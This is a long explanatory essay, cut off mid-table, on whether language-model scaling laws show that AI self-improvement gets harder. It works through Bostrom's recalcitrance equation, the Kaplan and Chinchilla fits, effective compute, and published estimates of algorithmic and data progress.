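# Whether training-compute scaling laws describe the recalcitrance of AI self-improvement

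## What are recalcitrance and training-compute scaling laws?

A training-compute scaling law relates the computing power used to train an AI model to how well the model performs. The returns diminish steeply, and some people take this as evidence that it will get harder and harder for AI systems to improve themselves. Whether they are right to do so depends on how the scaling law, an empirical curve for language models, relates to recalcitrance, an older and vaguer term for how hard it is to make a system smarter.

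The older idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

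His argument has no quantities in it. A machine might design a slightly better successor, which designs one that is better by less, and so on until progress all but stops. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared the problem to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. The reaction grows if that number is above one and dies away if it is below. In Enrico Fermi's first pile, in 1942, the number was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The counterpart for AI would be the return on reinvested thinking, meaning how much further an AI can improve itself using the ability it gained from its last improvement.

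### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by quality, that people or the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for a given gain. Katja Grace calls the equation true by definition in *Superintelligence 6*, her reading-group notes on the chapter, and that seems right. Bostrom gave no units for any of the equation's terms.

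Even so, separating effort from recalcitrance shows something people often overlook, that progress can speed up while improvement gets harder. Suppose a team puts in 10 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence takes 5 units. The system gains 2 points a year. Some years later the easy ideas have been used up and a point takes 10 units, but effort has grown to 40 units a year, so the system gains 4 points a year. Recalcitrance and the pace of progress have both doubled. If effort had grown only to 15, the pace would have dropped to 1.5 points a year. Evidence that improvement is getting harder therefore doesn't show whether progress is slowing unless we also know how effort is changing.

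When a system improves itself, the effort going into that improvement depends on how good the system already is. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point where the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. Most useful technology is far from that point. Grace's notes give the example of Google making its search product 10 percent faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5 percent of their hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. An AI that did most of the research at an AI company would speed up its own improvement much more.

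Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, put this into symbols. Let I be the system's intelligence and let effort be αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β that of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in a straight line with I, the growth in the numerator and the growth in the denominator cancel, and the system ends up gaining the same amount every year. There are cases in between. Let recalcitrance rise only with the square root of I, and progress goes on speeding up, though less than exponentially; let it rise with the square of I, and progress slows. The race between effort and difficulty is the subject of economists' growth models of research, which also give it measurable units.

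Benthall expected recalcitrance to limit self-improvement. He argued that a system can improve its predictions through software alone only until it performs perfect inference at the full speed of its hardware, after which it needs faster machines and more data. Some such ceiling must exist, but we can't infer from this how far below it present systems are, and that distance is what matters for AI progress over the next several years.

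Bostrom considered recalcitrance separately for algorithms, content and hardware. He found it hard to judge for algorithms, but thought it might be very low if a single missing insight arrived when everything else was in place. It might also be very low for content, meaning what a system knows, because a capable AI could quickly read what humanity has already written. Hardware looked easy to increase at first, since a project can buy more of it.

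Commenters on Grace's notes doubted the points about content and hardware. One asked why a human-level AI would not have already read most of the internet on its way to that level. A project that found hardware cheap and helpful would surely also have bought plenty before then. This is roughly what happened, as language models learned from web text on very large numbers of chips from early on. Any argument for a fast takeoff driven by software therefore depends mostly on algorithms. Scaling laws, however, come from experiments in which researchers left the algorithm mostly unchanged and increased everything else.

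### How a scaling law works

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To establish a scaling law, researchers use the same method to train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record how well each one predicts text it has not seen, and fit a curve to the results.

They record the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the test text. A loss of 3, in natural-logarithm units, corresponds to a "perplexity" of e³, or about 20, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

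Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The models behind their main results shared one architecture, the Transformer, and learned from one collection of web pages. Within that architecture the details hardly mattered: the team could vary the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on loss. Scale mattered a great deal, and very regularly. With training compute C, well divided between model size and data, they found

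L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the way of cutting text into tokens. The exponent is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. To halve the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million.

A curve of this form falls toward zero if compute grows without end. Real text does not allow that, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend would have to flatten eventually. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted

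L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, which they put at 1.69, is the irreducible loss: the unpredictability of the text itself. The other two terms are the penalties for a model of finite size and for a finite amount of training, and their exponents came out at α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed compute budget C, a larger model must be trained on less data. When size and data are chosen to minimize the loss, both penalties shrink in proportion to C raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), an exponent of about −0.154 here. Halving the reducible part of the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times the compute. The earlier figure of a million differs because it refers to halving the whole loss under a formula with no floor.

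Chinchilla, the model that came out of this work, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for it, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ninety times the compute would lower the total to about 1.81. The formula has no term for what a model can do, so it can't show whether a drop of that size matters in practice.

The Chinchilla paper also showed that a scaling law can depend heavily on what it holds fixed. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending extra compute mainly on model size, so that ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of that advice to the use of the same learning-rate schedule for every length of training, which understated how well shorter runs could do. When they matched the schedule to the length of each run, they found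 that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Their model, Chinchilla, used about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and beat it on a wide range of tests.

### What has changed since

Both formulas are now out of date, and the Chinchilla one changed when it was refitted to its own data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a published chart and refitted the curve. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and had produced error bars so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. With the corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute, down from about 90 times. The general picture still holds, but the compute figure should be treated as rough because refitting the same data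 changed it so much.

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the lower-compute runs in the original data and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times more compute. The predictions became less accurate as the gap in compute widened. Their alternative model treats training as a noisy descent on a simple mathematical surface, with batch size and the number of updates as separate inputs. It predicted losses at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs they fitted it to, but their largest runs used about a ten-thousandth of the compute that went into Chinchilla. It is still unclear why loss should follow a power law, the question that motivates *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

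AI companies still use loss as a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record and proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for the industry. Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 paper and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. But companies now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training process rewards success. Loss does not register that stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss. Yet GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149.

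The gap seems to be general, at least among models whose weights are public. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. He estimated that the scores of open reasoning models with the same perplexity rise over time about 52 percent as fast as those of the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). He was unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

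A scaling law applies to one method at a time. A plot of loss over time combines the effects of larger training runs and better methods, so it is not a scaling law, although the two can look alike. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss at OpenAI had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, which no scaling law rules out.

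### Three uses of compute, and effective compute

"Compute" can refer to several things that are easy to confuse. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 each, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

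Experiment compute is used to test research ideas. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues trained about 400 models before Chinchilla. In one of their three methods, they compared models at nine compute budgets, the largest about 1/190 of Chinchilla's, and extrapolated the results to larger budgets.

Inference compute is the compute used to run trained models, including any that do research. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token and running the model takes about 2, so the operations that trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens would be enough to run it over 4.2 trillion. A company with enough compute to train a model can therefore run it a great deal. All three uses draw on the same stock of chips, so more compute for one leaves less for the others.

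Better methods stretch the stock. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance: when the need halves, A doubles. Epoch AI uses the term "software efficiency" for much the same thing, with capability as the measure of performance. The Chinchilla result was a gain of this kind. Before it, most developers trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever the size of the model. Under the corrected formula, matching Chinchilla's loss on 300 billion tokens would have taken a model of some 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times the compute. (The exact multiple is sensitive to the fit.)

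Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations, and a year later its researchers can reach the same performance with a quarter of that. A has risen from 1 to 4. If the company also triples its training compute to 3 × 10^25 operations, its effective compute is 1.2 × 10^26, twelve times the earlier figure. With no new chips, it would still be 4 × 10^25. On the 2020 curve, a twelvefold increase in effective compute cuts the loss by about 12 percent, regardless of how much of the increase came from chips and how much from better algorithms.

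The calculation assumes that A is the same at every scale, which is often false. Training on 300 billion tokens was inefficient for a model of Gopher's size but close to ideal for one with about 15 billion parameters. The change that saved so much compute at Chinchilla's scale would therefore have saved almost none for the smaller model.

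## Can a law about training compute show that self-improvement gets harder?

The steepness of the scaling curves suggests a short argument against an intelligence explosion:

1. Each further gain in an AI system's performance takes a multiple of the compute already in use.
2. A system that improves itself must pay for its gains at that rate.
3. Recalcitrance therefore rises steeply as the system improves, and self-improvement slows down.

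The first premise describes the training of language models fairly well. *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, a 2022 blog post, gives the usual wording, that a constant decrease in loss takes a constant factor more data or parameters. Under a power law, this is true of equal percentage decreases, but equal absolute decreases take larger factors as the loss falls. On the 2020 curve, lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.9 takes about twice the compute, and lowering it from 2.1 to 2.0 takes about 2.7 times the compute.

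The second premise is the doubtful one. Few people defend it outright, though several come close.

### Versions of the argument

In 2013, seven years before Kaplan and colleagues published their curve, Yudkowsky sketched an "intelligence fizzle" as one possible answer to his question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". In this scenario, a linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. An AI that invests w units of work in itself gets back log(w), and if it reinvests that, it gets back log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round returns 6.908 and the second returns 6.915. The third round's return is less than 0.00001 higher than the second's.

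That was not his own view. He expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware, and pointed to computer chess, where a modern program on a ten-year-old computer plays better than a ten-year-old program on a modern one.

Benthall reached a pessimistic conclusion about self-improvement in 2017 without using a scaling curve. Besides the ceilings on accuracy and speed, he argued that a system can't improve its "prior", meaning what it assumes before it sees any data, because anything it learns counts as data by definition. The remaining way to improve is to collect more data from the world, and Benthall left open how many resources that would take. He didn't think the argument was decisive.

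Benthall's argument seems weakest in its treatment of the prior. In machine learning, the architecture and training method play much of the role of a prior, since they affect what a network learns easily. Researchers improve both by running experiments. These experiments produce data, as his scheme requires, but the data are about which methods learn well, and an AI company can collect them on its own computers without waiting for the outside world.

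The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He cited a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In each field, the computing power used had grown exponentially while performance had grown only linearly. He also pointed out that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he found implausible. If intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence needs hardware that grows faster than exponentially.

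Toby Ord, another philosopher, applied this kind of reasoning to the scaling laws in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defined accuracy as the inverse of the loss. On the 2020 curve, the compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists seldom call a problem tractable when the compute it requires grows anywhere near that fast. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before, and Ord remarked that in other areas of life we would certainly hope to notice a difference after spending 70 times as much. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the industry had already halved the loss once, using roughly a million times the compute.

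That number depends a lot on the measure, and is about 49 for the reducible part of the loss alone. The Chinchilla curve bends because its formula includes an irreducible loss, so the bend is weak evidence of how hard it is to build a better model, though Ord took it as a sign of still worse returns.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the argument about data. It argued that models need exponentially more training data for linear improvements, and that companies already train on a good part of the internet and of all books. The author guessed that they use 10 percent, in which case adding the other 90 percent would bring only a modest gain. The post also argued that better algorithms would not help much, because the biggest savings come early. In sorting, for example, the large improvement was from BubbleSort in 1956 to QuickSort in 1959, and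 later algorithms have been only slightly better. When a reader questioned the point about algorithms, the author agreed that it was the weakest part of the argument.

Most of these writers don't assert the second premise. Ord allowed that AI systems might become good enough to look for better algorithms themselves, and might then improve a good deal before the process ran out. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made the premise conditional. They wrote that if stronger AI comes from massive computational resources, there are hard limits to what software updates alone can do. If scaling matters far more than better algorithms, an AI would mostly have to acquire more resources to become smarter. That conditional claim is reasonable, but whether the condition holds depends on how much progress comes from algorithms, which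 a scaling law can't show.

### What a scaling law holds fixed

One reader of the forum post replied that a scaling law describes a specific algorithm, so it isn't evidence against better algorithms. Good imagined a machine that designs a better machine, which would mean changing the algorithm.

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, looked at how often AI-written programs passed their tests. Increasing the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate from about 65 to about 75 percent. Extrapolating this trend gives a pass rate of about 80 percent for a billion-dollar model and 90 percent for a trillion-dollar one. But the record pass rates were already higher than these projections because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models.

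*Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a similar point about computational complexity, in response to critics such as the writer Ramez Naam, who estimated that an AI might only be able to design successors less intelligent than itself. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, but the difficulty applies to guaranteed, exact solutions in the worst case. Most of the difficulty goes away if a slightly longer route is acceptable. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length.

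The same curve can even be an argument for working on software. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) treats the compute in a scaling law as "logical" compute, an amount of calculation that better hardware, algorithms and systems can supply with fewer resources. Because returns diminish, progress then depends on repeated gains in efficiency. Lu's argument shows that a steep curve makes those gains more valuable, but not that they will happen.

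Scaling laws and recalcitrance also have different units. The input to a scaling law is compute, while recalcitrance is the design effort needed for a given improvement. Two companies could have models on exactly the same curve, but one might need ten researchers for a year to find a method that halves the compute for a given loss, while the other needs a thousand researchers for a year. Software recalcitrance would be a hundred times higher at the second company, although the two scaling laws are identical.

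Nor does a scaling law contain any time. It relates a level of compute to a level of loss, whereas Bostrom's equation is about how fast a system improves. With effective compute in place of training compute, the 2020 curve becomes

L = (C₀ / (A × C))^0.050

If training compute C stays fixed and efficiency A triples every year, the loss falls by about 5 percent a year. If A grows ninefold every year, the loss falls by about 10 percent a year. The exponent is 0.050 in both cases. It determines how much a gain in efficiency lowers the loss, and because it is small, even a large gain lowers the loss only a little. But the growth of A depends on how well research is going, and no experiment that holds the method fixed can measure that growth.

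### Two ways to lower the curve

Ord wrote that algorithmic improvements had been cutting the compute needed by a factor of about 3 each year, but that they changed only the constant in front of the formula. So if progress took exponentially more compute before these improvements, it still does afterward.

Two hypothetical methods illustrate the difference between changing the constant and changing the exponent. Both modify the old method, which follows the 2020 curve and has an exponent of 0.050. Method 1 cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 at every scale. Method 2 raises the exponent to 0.060 and matches the old method at 10^20 operations. The table gives the compute each new method needs to match the old one.

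| Compute with the old method | Method 1: lower constant | Method 2: better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | 3.3 × 10^21 (3 times less) | 4.6 × 10^21 (2.2 times less) |
| 10^26 operations | 3.3 × 10^25 (3 times less) | 1.0 × 10^25 (10 times less) |

Method 1 saves more compute at the smaller budget, but method 2 is well ahead at the larger one, and its advantage keeps growing with scale. Halving the loss also takes only about 100,000 times the compute with method 2, compared with about a million times with method 1 or the old method. That is still a very large increase, so a better exponent weakens diminishing returns but doesn't remove them.

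Ord's description now looks too simple. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress in AI has mostly favored large training runs, as the Chinchilla result did. The real pattern is therefore closer to method 2 than method 1.

Even lowering the constant helps more than Ord's comparison suggests, because researchers can do it repeatedly. Twelve or thirteen successive threefold cuts would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about a million, enough to halve the loss on the 2020 curve without increasing training compute. At one cut a year, this would take until about 2038. If automated research made the cuts ten times as fast, it would take about 15 months. Both estimates assume that later cuts are no harder to find than the first, and the two sides disagree about whether that is true.

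In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord predicted that the boost from adding compute would become roughly half as important as it had been since 2020, with appreciable slowing from 2027 on. He thought AI researchers would matter comparatively more as a result. So even someone who finds the returns to compute very poor can think that much depends on research.

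### Do better methods get harder to find?

The second premise is therefore not true in general, so the inference from scaling laws to recalcitrance fails. The conclusion could still be true, though, because better methods might be at least as hard to develop as better hardware.

Thorstad's separate argument that self-improvement gets harder is the better of his two because it measures research effort directly. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, took eighteen times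 as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not change this, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it.

Thorstad's claim that recalcitrance has been rising depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. But with a doubling every two years, chips gained about three million times as many transistors per year at the end of the period as at the beginning, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom's equation is about absolute gains, so if intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen enormously. If intelligence instead grows by the same amount with each doubling, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold.

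AI research has the same problem of scale. Self-improvement depends on research ability, and a 5 percent cut in loss might make a model slightly better or much better at research.

Some evidence, also indirect, suggests the opposite. Yudkowsky observed that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains don't seem to have become much harder to improve, though he called this comparison incredibly oversimplified. Drugs, crops, chips and brain evolution are all very different from training algorithms, so it would be better to measure AI research itself.

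Such measurements are at an early stage. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls recursive improvement poorly understood and proposes that researchers identify each mechanism, measure its current effect and fit a scaling law to it. Unlike the existing laws, a law of that kind could provide evidence about recalcitrance.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more optimistic about software. It predicts that physical growth in computing will run into limits within a decade, after perhaps another 10,000-fold increase in the largest training runs, while progress in algorithms could speed up dramatically. It also cautions that AI might, like most new technologies, raise researchers' productivity only once, and a one-time increase can't sustain itself.

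### Costs that software progress still has to pay

Better software needs no new chips, but finding it and putting it to use takes compute and time. The most direct reason is that a researcher with an idea for a training method usually has to train models to find out whether it works. In the comments on *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, its author argues that an AI trying to improve its training algorithm has to test the new one, much as a physicist has to test a theory. If automated researchers could produce ideas with almost no effort but testing them still took a lot of compute, progress would depend on how many tests a company could run. Compute would then be part of design effort, and the distinction between the two would support the optimist's case much less.

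Some improvements also work only in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Capability equals A × T while A is below T, and stays at T² once A reaches T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 has no effect unless T also increases.

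Real progress may not behave that way. The same paper suggests that researchers may have favored methods for large runs because their compute kept growing. If compute were fixed, researchers or an AI might look for methods that make small runs more productive, as academic labs already do to some extent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale dependence can support arguments for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

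A better training method doesn't make an existing AI researcher any smarter. Someone has to use it to train a successor, which takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats this delay separately from "frontier hardness", its term for how quickly further improvements become less productive as capability rises. The distinction is useful because a system could be easy to improve and still improve slowly if training takes a long time.

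Yudkowsky gave an example of how much speed matters. An investment that returns 100-fold in a year is far worse than one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour, if the investor can keep reinvesting, because the hourly gains compound to about 6,300-fold over a year. He was imagining an AI that edits its own code, which might take hours. An AI that has to train its successor from scratch would take much longer per round. If each generation doubled the pace of research, training one every month would allow twelve doublings in a year, or a 4,096-fold gain, while training one every six months would allow only a fourfold gain.

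## How much progress has come from software, and did it depend on growing compute?

Researchers infer gains in algorithmic efficiency from the improvement that added compute doesn't explain, because they can't measure them directly. A scaling law predicts how well a model would do if its developer used more compute with the old method, and any improvement beyond that counts as software progress. If a new model matches one from three years earlier with a twenty-fifth of the compute, software has improved about 2.9-fold a year.

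*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this method with how economists measure productivity, which is the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Both methods have the same weakness. For AI, the leftover includes better training data as well as better algorithms, along with any error in the scaling law or in the estimates of each model's compute.

### Estimates from past models

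Many later papers start from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The team collected the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and training token counts for more each year. The best-fitting rates implied that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the gain is a factor of 22,000. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, and the team attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to this growth.

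The researchers were cautious about the factor of 22,000. Their data did not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain, and better methods and larger runs had arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. They also assumed in their preferred formula that a new method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Versions in which the scaling exponents could vary predicted the held-out models almost as well, so the data did not rule out that improvements depend on scale.

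Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found another problem with the 2024 calculation, which treats all labs as equally good at any given time. If the labs with better methods tended to use smaller datasets, extra data will look less useful than it is, and the calculation will credit too much of the improvement to software. Historical data of this kind give a data exponent of around 0.04, compared with 0.366 for the corrected Chinchilla curve, which comes from runs that all used one method. Because the calculation divides by this exponent to get the rate of progress, Whitfill's first-pass estimate was that the growth rate is about nine times too high, which would reduce threefold growth a year to about 13 percent a year.

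Software progress can also be estimated from what models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines this measure with data on compute. The time horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Within two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, it rose with training compute to the power of 0.45. At that rate, a 3.3-fold increase takes about 14 times the compute. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for software. The estimate includes some of the gains from later stages of training, which the 2024 study excluded, but the exponent comes from only those two families.

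Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* in February 2026. His best guess was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, counting all stages of training, though he wrote that his answer might change from day to day. One source of uncertainty is that some estimates compare successive models that reach the same capability with less compute, and a few unusual pairs can distort these badly. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 240-millionfold. There is also too little public information about the compute used after pretraining to work out a trend for that stage.

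Newer estimates for pretraining were higher than the 2024 one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, measured progress with the index instead of loss. It estimated software gains of about 6× a year by its main method, and 10× and 20× by its other methods. The paper didn't have enough data at different scales to test whether the gains depend on scale.

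The simplest measure of software progress is how long it takes to train a model to GPT-2's loss. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut this time by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This measure needs no fitted curve, but GPT-2's performance is very low by today's standards.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
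|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5× to 64×, after a later update |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | about 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | about 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho's 2026 best guess | All of training | about 10× | 2× to 50× (80 percent interval) |
| Time to reach GPT-2's loss | Pretraining at one low level of performance, 2019–2026 | about 2.5× | not given |

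These estimates share much of their data and many of their assumptions, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A comparison between GPT-3 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b depends less on statistics. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho calculated that this implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. "Several times a year" seems a fair description of the measured rate, but it is less clear what the rate measures.

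### How much of it is better data?

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient. Ho found it hard to believe that algorithms alone could produce that gain, because the two models' designs aren't that different.

Millidge (2025), in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argued that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that compute doesn't explain, because much of that progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train on web text with little selection. They now filter it heavily, choose the mix of sources carefully and add synthetic text written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want the model to do well. They also spend billions of dollars on data. Ho found this persuasive and thought data probably accounted for most of the gains,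 though he wasn't sure the numbers supported this.

Some of the largest reductions in training compute come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities using about 3 percent of its training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation is also of limited use for self-improvement, because it reproduces an existing level of ability with less compute but needs a stronger model to be trained first.

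Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment to separate the effects of data and algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of training text. They trained the recipes on the different collections, with up to 10^19 operations per run, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved it 3.7-fold.

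Together, the two gains came to about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give. Even the combined gain is far below the estimates from past models. Patel and Han suggested that their runs were too small to show many of the gains, and that their measure doesn't capture how model research made very large runs possible. Training at that scale can become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the work on architectures went into preventing this.

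The 12-fold gain from data is also unlikely to hold at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a great deal. A large model can absorb much more, and needs so much text that strict filtering might leave too little. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering stops helping once there is enough compute.

If data is the main source of progress, the prospects for automated research depend on whether AI systems can keep improving it. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web crawl, and selecting from a fixed stock can improve the data only so much. But comparing datasets by training models on them is a well-defined task that automated researchers might do well. Ho raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion driven only by better reinforcement learning environments, though he didn't know how far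 that could go. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

### Improvements that need large training runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most serious challenge to the usual reading of these estimates. It tries to trace the 22,000-fold gain to specific inventions, but finds far too few to account for it.

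They began with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one. The table shows how much compute each modern component saved.

| Component | What it does | Newer choice against older | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Transforms signals inside each layer | SwiGLU against GeLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | Rotary against sinusoidal | 1.44× |
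| Normalization | Keeps signals in a stable range | Before each step against after it | 1.87× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the training steps over time | Three common schedules | under 1.05× |
| Optimizer | Turns errors into changes to the parameters | AdamW against SGD | 1.67× |

Multiplying the gains measured for individual changes overstates the total. A modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as a "retro" version with four of the changes reversed at once, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives 3.55. The parts of a modern model may be suited to each other, so that replacing just one does more damage than replacing them all.

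They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes, the largest with under 30 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each. The reducible loss fell with compute to the power of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage more than doubles with each tenfold increase in its training compute. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to the largest training runs of 2017 gives about 77 times. The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the later refinements had little effect on it.

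The other change that depended on scale was the switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues used the published formulas to calculate the gain from switching, but nobody knows how closely developers had followed Kaplan's advice.

Putting everything together for a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they arrived at these gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
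|---|---|
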